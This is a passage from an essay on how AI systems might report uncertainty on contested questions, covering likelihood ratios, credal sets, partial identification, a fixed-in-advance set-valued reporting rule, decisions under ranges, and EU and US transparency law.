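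Broad claims raise a more basic problem. The claim that the government caused a famine could mean that it deliberately seized grain or that it neglected the harvest. Suppose investigators find an order sealing the grain stores, and the chance of finding one is 50 per cent if the government seized grain, 10 per cent if it was negligent and 5 per cent if drought caused the famine.

| Share of "the government did it" given to deliberate seizure | Chance of finding the order if the government did it | Likelihood ratio against drought | Probability that the government did it, starting from 0.5 |
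|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 30% | 6 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 46% | 9.2 | 0.90 |

The likelihood ratio therefore depends on a prior over the versions of the claim, just as the Bayes factor for precognition depended on the width of the prior. The system could avoid this by reporting separate ratios, 10 for seizure against drought and 2 for negligence against drought. That works for a claim with two versions, but "class conflict caused the revolution" could have hundreds. Likelihood ratios are therefore most useful for specific evidence about specific claims. For broad theories, the system would need to publish the weight it gave each version.

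### Reporting a range of probabilities

When people can't agree on a prior, a system can report a credal set, which is a set of admissible probabilities, instead of a single number. The statistician Peter Walley developed the theory in a 1991 book. He described uncertainty about an event by the most you would pay for a ticket worth a pound if the event happens, and the least you would sell that ticket for. Someone who knows little about the event can reasonably leave a gap between the two prices.

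In a later model of Walley's, the set contains every Beta prior with the same number of imaginary trials. With two imaginary towns, three successes in four real towns give an estimated success rate between 0.50 and 0.83. With 300 successes in 400, the range shrinks to between 0.746 and 0.751. The number of imaginary towns is a choice, and with ten of them the range for the four real towns is 0.21 to 0.93. The set has to be limited, because evidence could never narrow the range if the set contained every possible prior. A likelihood ratio of 6 would raise every prior between 0 and 1, but the range would still run from 0 to 1.

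New evidence can also widen the range of probabilities. Suppose everyone gives a claim a probability of exactly 0.5, and then a newspaper asserts it. If readers' estimates of how often the paper is right vary from 40 to 75 per cent, their probabilities for the claim will now range from 0.40 to 0.75.

Economists reach similar ranges by a different method. Manski calls a quantity partially identified when the data and some credible assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Suppose 70 per cent of the workers in a survey reply, and 20 per cent of those who reply lost their jobs after a rise in the minimum wage. Then at least 14 per cent of the whole sample lost their jobs. The 30 per cent who didn't reply might all have kept their jobs or all have lost them, so the true share is between 14 and 44 per cent. Surveying more workers doesn't narrow the range if the same share fail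 to reply.

The replies alone show only that the figure lies between 14 and 44 per cent. Researchers often assume that those who don't reply resemble those who do, which gives exactly 20 per cent. A flat prior for the missing workers gives a best estimate of 29 per cent. A prior that covers every causal model, like the one in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, keeps the whole range open, but the probability of each value within it still depends on the prior. An AI system that reported the full range beside its own estimate would show users how much its prior had contributed.

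Manski proposes a Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Some additional assumptions are still worth making. In his example, the records of three clinicians each give a range for the chance that patients survive a treatment: 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If it is credible that the clinicians' patients have the same chance of survival, the true figure must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. Even the widest range, 0.5 to 1, helps because it sets the lower limit.

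### A rule fixed in advance

A system that reports a range still has to decide what goes into it. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes fixing a rule in advance so that the system has no choice. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also see the answer, so 10 per cent would drive them away, 90 per cent would attract them, and either answer would come true. A system that picked one of these numbers would therefore also be choosing how likely the startup is to succeed.

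Heitzig's rule is to report the smallest set of probabilities that matches the outcomes it would produce, however readers narrow it down. The calculation starts from the chance of success if the system gave no answer, which is 40 per cent in the example. It then adds the chance that would result from announcing 40 per cent, and so on until no new values appear. This gives a range from 10 to about 26 per cent, with a few isolated values up to 40. It excludes 90 per cent because the calculation never reaches it. A more even-handed version, which includes every self-fulfilling answer, gives 10 to 90 per cent. Heitzig regards the choice between the two versions as a real modelling decision.

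Heitzig's rule addresses self-fulfilling answers rather than disputed priors. The system would still have to predict how readers will react, and two systems with different priors would report different sets. He mentions sensitivity to the prior only as another area where sets might be useful. But the idea of fixing the rule in advance also applies to priors. A developer could publish which priors the range will cover before anyone knows what answers they give, which would stop it from adding an extreme prior to make an inconvenient finding look doubtful.

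Ranges are also hard to score, because a system that always answers "between 0 and 100 per cent" is never wrong. Heitzig avoids this by scoring the individual probabilities from which the system builds its set. When priors are disputed, an auditor could separately score the forecasts made under each prior.

### When a range is too wide to use

Many researchers dislike ranges because they seem useless. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested allowing for the worst case when people don't reply to surveys, but Cochran later decided that the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. Manski reports that climate modellers combine their models into a single projection partly because they think policymakers need one.

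People can still make decisions with a range. Suppose a city can keep a job-training scheme that places 50 per cent of its trainees in work, or switch to a new one that would place between 30 and 80 per cent. Keeping the old scheme could mean missing out on 30 percentage points, while switching could lose 20. Manski favours minimising the maximum regret, which is the most a choice could fall short of the best one. Here that means switching. If the city can split its trainees, the same rule puts 60 per cent of them in the new scheme, which limits the shortfall to 12 points. A more cautious council might look only at the worst result and keep the old scheme. Choosing between these rules is a value judgement, and reporting the range leaves it to the council.

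The width of a range matters most when the range includes the point at which the decision would change. In the four-town example, the flat and sceptical priors gave answers on opposite sides of the council's 80 per cent threshold, so the council needs to know that they disagree. It could have ignored the difference if both answers had been above the threshold. Heitzig suggests a similar rule for Scientist AI's guardrail, in which the system could release an answer, withhold it or refer the case to someone else, depending on the highest estimate of harm in the set.

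On balance, a chatbot should answer contested questions with a range, a central estimate and the assumption that affects the estimate most. For the soldiers, it could say that the probability is about 63 per cent, but could be anywhere from 17 to 95 per cent depending on which newspapers one trusts. A range is less convenient than a single figure, but a reader given only the figure might think the records had settled the matter. Ranges are less useful if the chatbot gives a wide one for every political question, because readers will learn to ignore them. The range should be narrow where the evidence is good, even if people still argue about the question.

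### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators. Annex XI lists the contents, which include training methods, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and how the provider obtained and selected its data. This would probably cover the prior of a system like Scientist AI. It should also cover much of a chatbot's training mix, and arguably its instructions to raters. The list doesn't mention system prompts or the probabilities a model gives on contested questions.

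The public would see much less, because this documentation goes to the authorities on request. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, which can show where the data came from but not how much it affects an answer. Providers of open-source models must also publish this summary, but they are exempt from the technical documentation unless their models pose a systemic risk.

New state AI laws in the United States have other aims. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act has a similar focus. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the legislature has since postponed, concerns discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. It might apply to a prior about whether an applicant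 will repay a loan, but not to one about why a revolution began. Federal guidance on political bias in the models that agencies buy comes closer to covering priors on contested questions, but a vendor could satisfy it by testing only the model's tone.

A New York City law on hiring software could serve as a template. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year and must publish a summary of the results, including how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. A similar law for chatbots could require an auditor to publish the probabilities that each model gives to a fixed list of contested claims, and how much those probabilities vary with wording and language. The law shouldn't set the correct probabilities, because the government would then be choosing the prior. Readers could still see how much the companies' models disagree.
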